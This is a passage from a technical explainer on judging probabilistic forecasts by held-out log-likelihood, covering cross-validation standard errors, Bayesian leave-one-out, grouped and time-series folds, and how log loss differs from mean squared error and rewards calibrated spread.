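Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, use a stricter criterion. They compute a separate 95% interval for each model's mean log-likelihood and call one model better only if the two intervals don't overlap. With 10,000 test outcomes, each interval in the example above would extend 0.014 nats on either side of the mean, so the two would overlap even though the paired difference would be five standard errors from zero.

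### Standard errors when the fits share data

The formulas above treat the n logarithms as independent. In cross-validation they are not, because each outcome also helps to fit the models that predict the others. Bengio and Grandvalet showed in 2004 that three numbers describe the dependence: the variance a₁ of a single loss, the covariance a₂ between two losses in the same fold, and the covariance a₃ between losses in different folds. With f = n/k observations per fold, the variance of the cross-validated mean is

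[a₁ + (f − 1)a₂ + (n − f)a₃]/n.

The usual standard error includes only the a₁/n term. Bates and colleagues note that a₂ and a₃ are typically positive, which makes this standard error too small.

Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that no estimator based on a single run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for this variance under every distribution. Let μ be the unknown expected loss. The average squared loss has expectation a₁ + μ², the average product of two losses in the same fold has expectation a₂ + μ², and the average product across folds has expectation a₃ + μ². To reproduce the variance, an estimator must weight these averages by 1/n, (f − 1)/n and (n − f)/n. The weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expectation is the variance plus μ², and nothing in the run can remove the extra term. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) contrasts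 this with a scheme that averages over every possible training set of a given size. An unbiased variance estimator exists for that scheme in some cases, but the number of fits is usually prohibitive.

Bates and colleagues tested the usual confidence intervals for cross-validated error in a logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 inputs, scored by misclassification rate. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual variance estimate was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be 1.6 times as wide. To correct this, the researchers set a fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the result with the mean loss on the fold set aside. They estimate the error of cross-validation by averaging the squared gap over many splits and subtracting the part due to that fold's own noise. In a close variant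 of the experiment, the corrected intervals missed 13% of the time.

The usual standard error is right in large samples when an analyst fits a model by maximum likelihood and scores it by log loss. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) derives an exact formula that separates an observation's effect as a test case from its effect as a training case. In this setting, the training effect disappears from the leading term of the variance, because the parameters approach the values that minimise the expected log loss, and near a minimum small changes in the parameters barely alter the loss. With a loss that the fit does not minimise, the standard error can be wrong even in large samples. For a smoothing method scored by Brier's quadratic score, the terms it omits made up 45% of the leading variance. The 31% in the experiment of Bates and colleagues isn't evidence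 against log loss in ordinary regressions, since they used a different loss and had eleven times as many inputs as observations. With few observations per parameter, though, the standard error isn't guaranteed to be right for log loss either.

In the same analysis, O'Connell and Speiser find that the leading term of the variance is the same for every k, and that leave-one-out generally has the smallest variance, provided that more training data makes the score more stable. This contradicts the warning in many textbooks that leave-one-out is highly variable because its training sets overlap almost completely. The main reason to use five or ten folds is then that fitting takes less computation.

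Repeating cross-validation on reshuffled data measures only the noise from the random assignment to folds, not the sampling error. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of a normal distribution with known variance 1 from 100 observations, using five folds. The cross-validated log loss has a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats across reshufflings of the same data, compared with 0.07 nats across new samples of 100 observations. Reporting the spread of the repeated runs as a standard error would therefore understate the uncertainty by a factor of nine.

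### When two models are nearly the same

Bayesian statisticians usually compare models by leave-one-out cross-validation. They call the target the expected log predictive density, or elpd, and estimate it by a sum:

elpd_loo = Σ ln p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ is the data without observation i and p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ) is the model's predictive density, averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible given y₋ᵢ. The sum is n times the cross-validated mean log-likelihood with k = n.

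Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) studied the paired difference in elpd between two models and its usual standard error in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*. They found that the normal approximation worked well when one model was clearly better, but that it can fail when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when there are few observations. Outliers can also bias the estimated difference itself, and a wider interval doesn't correct that bias. They advise checking and improving the models before comparing them.

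Similar predictions are the most instructive case, because the problem can persist however large the sample. Take two regressions with the same known noise variance, one of which includes an extra input that has no effect. Let Z be the estimated effect of that input divided by its standard error, so Z is close to a standard normal variable. In large samples,

- the smaller model's true advantage in elpd is about Z²/2;
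- its estimated advantage is about 1 − Z²/2.

The two add up to 1, so if the sample happens to contain a strong spurious effect, the larger model looks good in cross-validation but predicts worse on new data. Leave-one-out scores the larger model higher whenever Z² exceeds 2, which happens in about 16% of samples, and more data don't reduce that share. This matches the limits that Sivula and colleagues derive, where the average estimated advantage stays at 0.71 of its standard deviation and the error has a skewness of −2.83, compared with zero for a normal distribution. Sivula and colleagues also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the observations at random, and found no practical benefit over the normal approximation.

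For prediction, the mistake matters little, because the smaller model's true advantage averages half a nat over the entire data set, or 0.0005 nats per outcome when n is 1,000. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the extra input has any effect, and leave-one-out is a poor way to answer that question.

### Leave-one-out without refitting

Refitting a Bayesian model once for every observation can take days. A shortcut uses only the fit to all the data. That fit typically consists of S random draws θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior distribution, which describes the plausible parameter values. The full posterior is proportional to the posterior without observation i, multiplied by the likelihood p(yᵢ|θ). Weighting each draw by 1/p(yᵢ|θₛ) therefore removes the observation's influence, and the estimate simplifies to

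p̂(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ) = 1 / [(1/S) Σₛ 1/p(yᵢ|θₛ)].

This is a harmonic mean of the likelihoods, so the smallest ones dominate it. If three draws give densities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, their ordinary mean is 0.24 and their harmonic mean is 0.03. For an influential observation, a few draws can determine the estimate. Pareto smoothing reduces this problem by replacing the largest weights with values from a curve fitted to the tail of their distribution. The curve's shape parameter, Pareto-k̂, also indicates whether the estimate is reliable. With more than about 2,000 draws, statisticians regard the estimate for an observation as reliable if k̂ is at most 0.7.

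Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, extended the checks from single observations to the total elpd. They ran each method 100 times on 37 combinations of models and data sets. Refitting for every observation, which most researchers treat as the gold standard, was wrong in some cases. It averages the densities over a finite number of draws, and if the observation is an outlier, the draws may not include the few parameter values that make it likely. Taking the logarithm of a noisy average also biases the result, downward for refitting and upward for the harmonic mean. In both cases the bias is about half the squared random error of the term.

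Vehtari and Bockting propose starting with the method that needs the least computation and moving to one that needs more when the first fails its check. Their rule is to trust a total only if its predicted error, combining random error and bias, is below 1 nat. For the importance-sampling shortcut, every k̂ must also be at most 0.7. One alternative draws from a mixture of all the leave-one-out posteriors, and it was accurate in more of their experiments than the shortcut.

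These checks detect only computational errors. A total that passes them can still have a large sampling error, about 22 nats for a correct normal model with 1,000 outcomes, so a computational error of 1 nat is harmless when evaluating a single model. But in the comparison between models with and without a useless extra input, the typical difference is below 1 nat, so the same error could reverse the ranking.

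### The relation to marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood p(y) is the probability density that a Bayesian model gives to the whole data set before seeing any of it. Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, proved that its logarithm is an exact sum of leave-one-out scores:

ln p(y) = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ,

where Lⱼ is the leave-one-out mean log score averaged over all subsets of j observations. The proof writes p(y) as p(yᵢ|y₋ᵢ) × p(y₋ᵢ) for each i in turn, averages the logarithms, and then treats each p(y₋ᵢ) in the same way until no data remain.

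As a small check, suppose that a coin has an unknown bias, that every bias is equally plausible beforehand, and that three tosses give heads, heads, tails. The marginal likelihood is 1/12, and its logarithm is −2.485. After s heads in t tosses, the probability under this model that the next toss is heads is (s + 1)/(t + 2).

- Leaving one toss out of three gives the two heads a probability of 1/2 each and the tail 1/4, so L₃ = −0.924.
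- Among the three pairs, the two heads predict each other with probability 2/3, and a head and a tail predict each other with probability 1/3, so L₂ = −0.868.
- A single toss with no earlier data has probability 1/2, so L₁ = −0.693.

The three terms add up to −2.485.

Ordinary leave-one-out uses only the last term, Lₙ. Porta Mana prefers the full sum because it covers the relation between model and data at every scale. But someone forecasting with a model fitted to n observations cares little about how it would have predicted from one observation or none. Those early terms depend heavily on the prior, the distribution of parameter values assumed before any data. If the parameter is the mean of a normal distribution, widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 4.6 nats but hardly changes the leave-one-out score.

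### Tuning on the score that one reports

Most models have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the depth of a tree, that the analyst chooses by trying several values. If the analyst keeps the setting with the best cross-validated score and reports that score, it will be too good on average. Part of the setting's lead is due to chance in these particular outcomes and won't carry over to new ones.

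Suppose 20 settings are equally good and that, apart from the noise they share, each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The best of the 20 will appear about 0.019 nats better than it is. With 100 settings, this difference rises to 0.025 nats. The shared noise doesn't add to the difference, because it moves all the scores together. Because the held-out outcomes have influenced the choice of q, the expected cross-validated log loss of the chosen q can fall below the conditional entropy.

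Nested cross-validation removes the optimism by putting the choice inside the fitting step.

1. Split the data into outer folds and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate every setting on the remaining data and choose the best.
3. Fit the model with that setting to all the remaining data, and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the logarithms.

With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the analyst fits 500 models in step 2 and five more in step 3. Different outer folds may lead to different settings, so the result describes the whole procedure of tuning and fitting, not one setting. The analyst runs step 2 on the full data set to obtain a model for use. The scheme of Bates and colleagues for widening intervals is also called nested cross-validation, but it doesn't remove the optimism from tuning.

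Nested cross-validation is most useful when there are many settings to compare and little data. If two settings differ by many standard errors, choosing between them produces almost no optimism. When data are plentiful, a single test set that is not used for tuning serves the same purpose with less computation.

### Groups and places

Random folds suit independent observations. When observations are dependent, the training set often contains data closely related to a held-out outcome, such as other measurements of the same patient. A model can use those data to predict the outcome, so the score measures performance on an easier task than the one the forecaster will face.

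Suppose a clinic measures each patient many times. Patient g has a personal level b_g, drawn from N(0, 1), and each measurement adds independent noise with variance 1. Under random folds, the model can estimate b_g almost exactly from the training data, so it can forecast N(b_g, 1) with a log loss of about 1.419 nats. For a new patient, the best forecast is N(0, 2), with a log loss of 1.766. The difference of 0.347 nats is the information in the patient's history. Random folds correctly estimate how well the model predicts another measurement of a known patient, but they overstate how well it will predict measurements of a new patient.

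Leave-group-out cross-validation, which holds out all of a patient's measurements together, is the right scheme for new patients. The log score can then use the joint density of those measurements. For two measurements of one new patient, the expected joint log loss is 3.387 nats. This is less than twice the 1.766 nats expected for a single measurement, because a correct model accounts for the tendency of the two to be high or low together.

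Riha, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation*, explain why the importance-sampling shortcut often fails here. When the model is fitted to all the data, the draws of b_g reflect the patient's measurements. Without those measurements, b_g could take almost any value found in the population, and the existing draws cover little of that range. The remedy is to average over b_g mathematically before computing the weights, which made importance sampling much more reliable in their comparison of 11 strategies. Without an accurate average over b_g, even refitting the model for every group could give unreliable results.

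Nearby places resemble each other, as repeated measurements do, so spatial studies hold out whole blocks of a map. In *Cross Validation for the log Gaussian Cox Process*, Montcho, Rue and colleagues (2026) argue for holding out regions when the data record where events occurred, such as earthquakes or wildfires. Deleting events at random leaves their surroundings in the training data and ignores the information in places where nothing happened. Montcho and colleagues instead remove all of a region, events and empty space, and score the model's joint forecast for it. The held-out region is then approximately independent of the training data. The size of the region should match the intended use, since filling a small gap in a map is easier than forecasting for a district with no records.

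### Time

Random folds turn time-series forecasting into interpolation. In a random walk, for example, each value equals the previous one plus independent noise from N(0, 1). Someone who knows the series up to yesterday can achieve an expected log loss of 1.419 nats at best for today's value. Someone who also knows tomorrow's value can forecast a normal distribution centred on the midpoint of yesterday's and tomorrow's values, with variance ½, and reduce the expected loss to 1.072 nats. With ten random folds, both neighbours of a held-out day are in the training set about 80% of the time, so a method that smooths across dates can obtain most of this advantage, which no real forecaster has.

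Rolling-origin evaluation respects the order of events. The analyst fits the model to the first t outcomes, scores its forecast of the next one, adds that outcome to the training data, and continues:

rolling-origin score = [1/(n − t₀)] Σ ln q₁:ₜ(yₜ₊₁|xₜ₊₁), summed from t = t₀ to n − 1.

Here q₁:ₜ is the predictive density from the model fitted to outcomes 1 to t, and t₀ is the size of the first training set. If the relationship changes over time, the analyst can drop the oldest outcomes as new ones arrive. For forecasts several steps ahead, training must stop at the date when the forecaster would have issued the forecast. Bayesian statisticians call the scheme leave-future-out cross-validation. If the scheme starts with no data, the one-step log scores sum to the log marginal likelihood, by the chain rule of probability.

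The scheme is less efficient than k-fold cross-validation. With a ten-parameter model, 200 outcomes and t₀ = 100, the average excess over the entropy is about 0.035 nats, compared with 0.028 for ten folds. Only 100 outcomes contribute to the score, which raises the standard error for a correct normal forecast from 0.05 to 0.07 nats.

Ordinary folds can remain valid for an autoregression, a model that predicts each value from the p values before it. The analyst first turns the series into rows, each with p past values as inputs and the next value as the outcome, and then assigns rows to folds at random. This works under three conditions:

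- The inputs include enough past values that the remaining errors are independent of one another.
- The relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same throughout the series.
- The model uses only the inputs in each row, and not the date or the row's position.

Under these conditions, a held-out error can't be predicted from the errors in other rows. The held-out value appears in later training rows, but only as an input. In a first-order autoregression, for example, it enters the estimated coefficient multiplied by the next day's error, which averages zero whatever the held-out value was. This leak therefore has no effect on the expected score to leading order, and the analyst can use every row for testing.

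If the model includes too few past values, neighbouring errors are correlated and a flexible method can exploit the correlation. Analysts can check for this by looking for autocorrelation in the held-out errors. The second condition is harder to verify. Random folds train on data from both before and after a change, so they can hide how badly a model would have done when the change happened. Rolling-origin evaluation is safer where a change is plausible.

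Forecasts issued before the event need no folds. When a weather service publishes a density q for tomorrow's temperature, the outcome cannot have influenced q. The mean log-likelihood of the published forecasts therefore directly estimates the forecaster's performance, including the effects of any tuning or human judgement. This holds only if the archive contains every forecast as issued. Forecasts made by rerunning today's model on past dates don't qualify, because the model's developers have already seen the outcomes.

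Dependence still affects the standard error of such a record. If a forecaster's scores have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and the correlation halves with each further day of separation, the variance of their mean is about three times what it would be for independent scores. A thousand daily forecasts then carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. The same correction applies to the paired differences between two forecasters' scores.

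## How does log-likelihood differ from mean squared error?

Mean squared error depends only on the centre of a forecast, while log-likelihood depends on the whole density. They rank models the same way when every forecast is normal with the same variance.

### One common spread

At outcome y, a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a log loss of

½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

If normal forecasts have the same standard deviation σ for every case, their average log loss over the held-out outcomes is ½ ln(2πσ²) + MSE/(2σ²), where MSE is the mean squared error. Models that share a fixed σ also share the first term, so the one with the lower squared error has the lower log loss. *Use of the likelihood for measuring the skill of probabilistic forecasts* (Jewson, 2018) gives this proof as part of a case for judging weather forecasts by likelihood. The value of σ affects the size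 of the difference in log loss between models, but not their ranking. Cutting the squared error from 1.2 to 1.0 lowers the log loss by 0.1 nats when σ is 1 and by 0.025 nats when σ is 2.

Each model may instead have its own σ. The average log loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error, as Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed for neural networks trained by least squares. Substituting that value gives

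½ ln(2πe × MSE) = 1.419 + ln RMSE,

where RMSE is the root mean squared error. This expression rises with the squared error, so the ranking is again the same. Lowering the RMSE by 10% is worth 0.105 nats.

*Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) uses this formula to convert squared errors to nats. Its models predict gene activity in single cells and are trained to minimise squared error, which isn't directly comparable with the cross-entropies of language models. The conversion adds no information to the squared error, and the paper notes that it is exact only if the errors are normal with the same variance for all genes. However, results from a few small models trained directly on log loss support the conversion.

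It is still a valid log loss, because it belongs to a definite density, the normal one with that variance. In expectation it therefore can't fall below the conditional entropy:

h(Y|X) ≤ 1.419 + ln RMSE.

A small squared error guarantees a low entropy, but a low entropy doesn't guarantee a small squared error.

Whether the two measures rank models the same way also depends on where σ comes from. The formula above takes it from the held-out errors, but in cross-validation the analyst has to estimate it from the training folds. Suppose one model has an RMSE of 0.5 on its training data and 1.0 on held-out data, while a second has 1.1 on both. If each takes its σ from the training errors, the first has a log loss of 2.226 nats and the second 1.514. The first model has the lower squared error on held-out data but the higher log loss, because it has overfitted and its σ is half its held-out RMSE.

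### What squared error rewards

For any point forecast m at input x,

E[(Y − m)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − m)².

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when m is the conditional mean. Averaged over the inputs, their sum is the counterpart of entropy plus divergence, and its minimum is the average conditional variance. Any density with the right conditional mean reaches that minimum, whatever its spread, skew or number of peaks. Bishop observes that least squares doesn't require normally distributed outcomes, but can't distinguish a normal distribution from any other with the same conditional mean and overall variance.

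*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) proves that a score for the mean of a predictive density is still a proper scoring rule. A forecaster can't improve the expected squared error by reporting a distribution other than the true one. But the rule isn't strictly proper, because many false distributions do equally well, which is how forecaster C tied with A.

Other error measures reward forecasts of other features of the distribution. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. Each day's price was the square of a normal variable with mean zero and a changing variance. The "statistician" knew the variance and forecast the conditional mean, the "optimist" always forecast 5, and the "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

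| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

Relative error here is the size of the error divided by the forecast. The statistician knows everything that can be known about the next day but wins only on squared error. The median minimizes expected absolute error, and for this skewed distribution it is 0.455 times the mean. Forecasting the median would lower the statistician's absolute error to 0.86, comfortably below the pessimist's. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or name the feature they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. A forecaster who issues a whole density avoids this problem, since users can compute whichever feature they need.

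Squared error isn't the only measure that rewards the mean. Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the measures with this property are those of the form

φ(y) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(y − m),

where φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(m) = m² gives squared error. For positive outcomes, φ(m) = −ln m gives y/m − ln(y/m) − 1. Apart from terms that depend only on y, this is the log loss of an exponential density with mean m.

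Log loss therefore becomes a measure of point forecasts whenever the analyst fixes the shape of the density and leaves only its location or scale free. A normal density with fixed spread gives squared error, as above, and a Laplace density, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, gives absolute error. *Halo* (2026), a paper on forecasting time series, also points out that each of these common training losses corresponds to an assumed distribution, even if the analyst never mentions one.

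### Two noise levels

Suppose cases come from two equally common groups, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. Every forecaster knows the mean of each group, so they all have a mean squared error of (1 + 9)/2 = 5.

The best normal forecast with a single variance uses σ² = 5 and has an expected log loss of 1.419 + ½ ln 5 = 2.224 nats. A forecaster who adjusts the spread to the group has an expected loss of 1.419 nats in the quiet group and 1.419 + ln 3 = 2.518 in the noisy group, for an average of 1.968. The difference is 0.255 nats, or 29% more density per outcome. Most of it comes from the quiet group, where the single spread is more than twice as wide as it should be and raises the expected loss by 0.405 nats. In the noisy group, it raises the expected loss by 0.106 nats.

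A third forecaster knows that there are two noise levels but not which one applies to a given case. The best density for the error is then an equal mixture of the two normal curves, which has a narrower peak and heavier tails than a single normal curve of the same variance. Its expected log loss is about 2.155 nats. Using the mixture instead of the single curve lowers the expected loss by 0.069 nats, and knowing which noise level applies lowers it by another 0.187. Neither change affects the squared error.

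The spread of a forecast affects decisions. If the outcome is demand for a product, a shop that wants to meet demand on 95% of days must stock 1.6 units above the mean in the quiet group and 4.9 in the noisy one. If it used the single spread for both groups, it would stock 3.7 units above the mean in each, and would run out on 11% of noisy days and almost never on quiet ones.

Log loss also weighs errors in the mean differently from squared error. If a normal forecast's centre is off by δ, its expected log loss is higher by δ²/(2σ²). An error of one unit raises expected log loss by 0.5 nats in the quiet group and 0.056 nats in the noisy one, but raises expected squared error by 1 in both. The two measures can therefore disagree even when both forecasters state the right spreads. Suppose the groups are the same size, forecaster P is off by 0.5 in the quiet group only, and forecaster Q is off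 by 1 in the noisy group only. P then has the lower expected squared error, and Q has the lower expected log loss.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5.125 | 2.031 |
| Q | 5.500 | 1.996 |

Q makes a larger error than P, but in a region where noise mostly hides it. Which ranking is more useful depends on how much harm an error does. If errors of the same size do equal harm everywhere, P gives better point forecasts.

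Squared error also ignores patterns over time, whereas Jewson points out that likelihood can account for correlated errors. Suppose a forecaster issues a joint normal density for two days, with a variance of 1 each day and a correlation of 0.8. Errors of +1 and +1 have the same mean squared error as errors of +1 and −1. The joint log loss is 1.88 nats for the first pair and 6.33 for the second, because the forecast made errors in opposite directions very unlikely.

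### Fitting with one measure and reporting the other

The weight 1/σ² matters for fitting a model as well as for scoring it. Suppose an analyst has 20 measurements of one unknown quantity, ten with a standard deviation of 1 and ten with a standard deviation of 3. Least squares estimates the quantity by the plain average, which has a variance of 0.25. Minimising the normal log loss with the correct standard deviations gives a weighted average in which each precise measurement counts nine times as much as an imprecise one, and the variance falls to 0.09. Modelling the spread can therefore reduce squared error too. *Halo* reports evidence of this for time series, where neural networks that learned a spread as well as a centre made better point forecasts.

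The same weighting can also worsen the fit to the mean. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained networks on a simple sine curve with very little noise. A network trained with squared error reached the best possible fit to the mean in about 100,000 updates, while one trained with log loss still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million.

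Both losses have their lowest expected value at the true mean, so the problem arises during training. Where the network fits badly at first, it learns to predict a large σ, which shrinks the corrections to the mean there. Training then concentrates on the regions that already fit well. In data on sliding objects, the cases that the network treated as noise were the most important to predict, because they recorded the physical interactions.

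Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each case's loss by σ^(2β), treating that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting β to 0 leaves log loss unchanged, and setting it to 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They found 0.5 usually gave the best compromise. The modified loss is only for training. They advise monitoring the model with the ordinary log loss, and also with RMSE to check the mean.

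### Two peaks

A mean can also be a value that almost never occurs. Suppose a dam upstream is equally likely to stay shut or release water tomorrow. The river level will be near 1 metre if it stays shut and near 5 metres if it releases water, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in either case. The mean is 3 metres, but the probability of a level within half a metre of that is less than one in a trillion.

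Forecasting 3 metres gives the lowest possible mean squared error, 4.04. Forecasting 5 metres gives 8.04, even though it is almost exactly right half the time. A normal density with mean 3 and variance 4.04 has an expected log loss of 2.117 nats, while the true density, which has two narrow peaks, has an expected log loss of 0.503 nats. Both densities have the same mean and therefore the same mean squared error, but the two-peaked forecast places on average five times as much density on the outcome.

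Suppose a warehouse floods if the river exceeds 4 metres. A flood would cost 100,000 euros, and sandbags to prevent it would cost 40,000. An owner who plans for the mean expects no flood and doesn't buy sandbags. An owner who uses the normal density calculates a 31% chance of a flood and an expected loss of 31,000 euros, and doesn't buy them either. The two-peaked density gives a 50% chance and an expected loss of 50,000 euros, so the sandbags are worth buying.

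The mean would be enough if the cost of each action rose in proportion to the river level, because the expected cost would then depend only on the expected level. With a threshold, or any other nonlinear cost, the average cost over the possible outcomes differs from the cost of the average outcome. Gneiting gives the general rule from decision theory of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution. A single density can serve users with different costs, while a point forecast is only safe for users whose best action depends only on the feature it reports.

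Bishop's experiment with a simulated robot arm shows the same problem. A network has to predict which angles of the arm's two joints will put the hand at a given position. The hand can reach many positions in two ways, with the elbow up or down. A network trained by least squares predicts the average of the two elbow angles, which straightens the arm and sends the hand to the edge of its reach. A second network predicts a mixture of two normal densities, and the centre of the more probable one can serve as a single prediction. On 1,000 test positions, the RMSE of the hand's position was 0.0578 with the first network and 0.0053 with the second, for an arm of total length 1.

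Squared error on the elbow angle would have given the wrong answer a better score here. When two angles are equally likely, choosing their average gives half the expected squared error of choosing either one, but the average puts the hand in the wrong place.

### Two reversals

If one of two forecasters issues the true conditional density, the other cannot have a better expected log-likelihood or mean squared error. The two measures can therefore rank forecasters in opposite orders only when both forecasts are imperfect. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Deshpande and colleagues constructed two cases in which the model with the higher held-out log-likelihood had the larger RMSE.

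The first example is a regression with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise. One model has a mean log-likelihood of −1.420 and an RMSE of 1.000. The other has a better log-likelihood, −1.389, but a worse RMSE, 1.025.

A short calculation accounts for these figures. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a normal forecast with the right centre and spread has an expected log loss of 1.419 nats and an RMSE of 1. A Laplace forecast with the right centre and spread would have a log loss of 1.347, so the wrong shape adds 0.072 nats. Shifting the centre of the Laplace forecast by 0.225 raises its RMSE to 1.025 and its log loss to about 1.392, close to the reported value. The misplaced centre adds less to the log loss than the wrong shape does, so the shifted Laplace forecast has a lower log loss than the normal forecast despite its higher squared error.

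The second case compares two Gaussian processes, flexible regression models that predict a normal density at each input. The fit with an RMSE of 0.737 has a higher log-likelihood than the fit with an RMSE of 0.355. Both forecasts are normal, so their spreads must explain why the less accurate fit scores better. If each fit had a constant spread equal to its RMSE, the log loss would be 0.383 nats for the more accurate fit and 1.114 for the less accurate one. The more accurate fit's actual spread eliminates this 0.73-nat advantage.

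Deshpande and colleagues fixed the noise at 1.6 in this example, which is enough spread to make the forecast with the better centre score worse. Its log loss is 1.41 nats if 1.6 is a standard deviation and 1.19 if it is a variance, and both exceed the other forecast's 1.114. A forecast can therefore have an accurate centre and still score badly because its spread is far too wide.

Deshpande and colleagues advise choosing a measure that fits the purpose, so someone who needs only the mean should compare models by squared error. Choosing by log-likelihood instead would raise the squared error by only 5% in the Laplace example but would more than quadruple it in the Gaussian-process example.

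The second reversal is also easy to repair. An analyst could keep the better estimate of the mean and re-estimate the spread from errors on data not used to fit the model. The resulting forecast would score better on both measures. Rejecting the model for its original log loss would discard a good estimate of the mean because the spread was badly chosen. In the Laplace example, the normal forecast already has the right spread, so the analyst would have to change its shape instead.

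### Separating the centre from the spread

A better log-likelihood may come from a better centre, a better spread or both. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) illustrates this with Monte Carlo dropout, which obtains a spread by randomly switching off parts of a neural network while it predicts. Its developers compared it with two other methods on ten data sets. Its log-likelihood was better or comparable on all ten, but its RMSE was also lower on nine, so the log-likelihoods alone don't show that dropout estimates uncertainty better. A method with a good enough centre can even have a higher log-likelihood than another method while estimating uncertainty worse.

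In the normal log loss, the squared-error term is divided by the variance, so it penalizes overconfidence as well as error. The log-variance term alone keeps falling as the forecast narrows. C differs from A only in spread, but it has a lower log-variance term and a squared-error term four times as large. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) therefore simplifies when it describes the squared-error term as the penalty for wrong predictions and the log-variance term as the penalty for over- or underconfidence.

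A more useful split compares each forecast with a normal density that has the same centre and one constant spread, equal to the held-out RMSE:

log loss = (1.419 + ln RMSE) + remainder.

The part in brackets depends only on the centre. The remainder measures the effect of the forecaster's own spread and shape. It is negative if they improve on the constant spread and positive if they do worse.

| Forecast | RMSE | 1.419 + ln RMSE | Log loss (nats) | Remainder |
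|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.000 | 1.419 | 2.226 | +0.807 |
| Two groups, one spread | 2.236 | 2.224 | 2.224 | 0.000 |
| Two groups, separate spreads | 2.236 | 2.224 | 1.968 | −0.255 |
| River level, two peaks | 2.010 | 2.117 | 0.503 | −1.614 |
| Laplace noise, lower RMSE | 1.000 | 1.419 | 1.420 | +0.001 |
| Laplace noise, higher RMSE | 1.025 | 1.444 | 1.389 | −0.055 |

In the Laplace comparison, the second model's centre lowers its log-likelihood by 0.025 nats relative to the first model, but its spread and shape raise it by 0.056, so its log-likelihood is 0.031 nats higher overall.

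The comparison density has a small advantage because the analyst sets its spread using the outcomes being scored. For normal errors, the advantage is about 1/(2n) nats, or 0.0005 with 1,000 outcomes. The analyst can also score a normal density with the forecast's mean and standard deviation, to separate the effect of width from that of shape. For a Laplace forecast with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre off by 0.225, this normal density has a log loss of 1.444 nats, the same as the constant-spread figure, so all of the improvement comes from the shape.

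## Why does log-likelihood reward calibrated uncertainty?

When a forecast density has the right centre, expected log loss is lowest if the density's spread matches the actual spread of the errors. Making the density too narrow or too wide raises the expected loss, though not by equal amounts.

### The cost of a misstated spread

Suppose the outcome is normal with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is a normal density with the right mean and standard deviation sσ. The expected squared error is σ², so the expected log loss is ½ ln(2πs²σ²) + 1/(2s²). Subtracting its value at s = 1, which is the entropy, leaves

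excess log loss = ln s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

The derivative is 1/s − 1/s³, which is negative below s = 1 and positive above it, so the minimum is at s = 1, where the excess is zero.

| Stated spread ÷ true spread | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.807 |
| 0.8 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.009 |
| 1.25 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.918 |

Near the minimum the excess is roughly (s − 1)², so a spread that is wrong by 10% gives an excess of only about 0.01 nats. The excess is 0.807 nats when the spread is half the correct value and 0.318 nats when it is double.

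This explains why forecaster C loses to B. C gains 0.347 nats by using X but loses 0.807 by stating half the true standard deviation. B's stated variance of 2 matches the variance of its errors, so B loses nothing through its spread. A forecaster who centres the density on X beats B if the stated standard deviation is between 0.61 and 2.08 times the true one.

The spread also has to cover what the forecaster doesn't know, so the right variance for someone who can't see X is the variance of the noise plus the variance of X. If B had allowed only for the noise e and issued N(0, 1), its expected log loss would have been 1.919 nats instead of 1.766.

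### The probability integral transform

In practice nobody knows σ, and the true spread may differ from case to case. Statisticians check the spread by looking at where the outcomes fall within the forecasts. Let Q(y|x) be the predicted probability of an outcome at or below y. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the value of Q at the outcome that occurred:

u = Q(y|x).

For X = 1 and Y = 1.2, the PIT is 0.58 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.66 for C. B assigned an 80% probability to values at or below 1.2.

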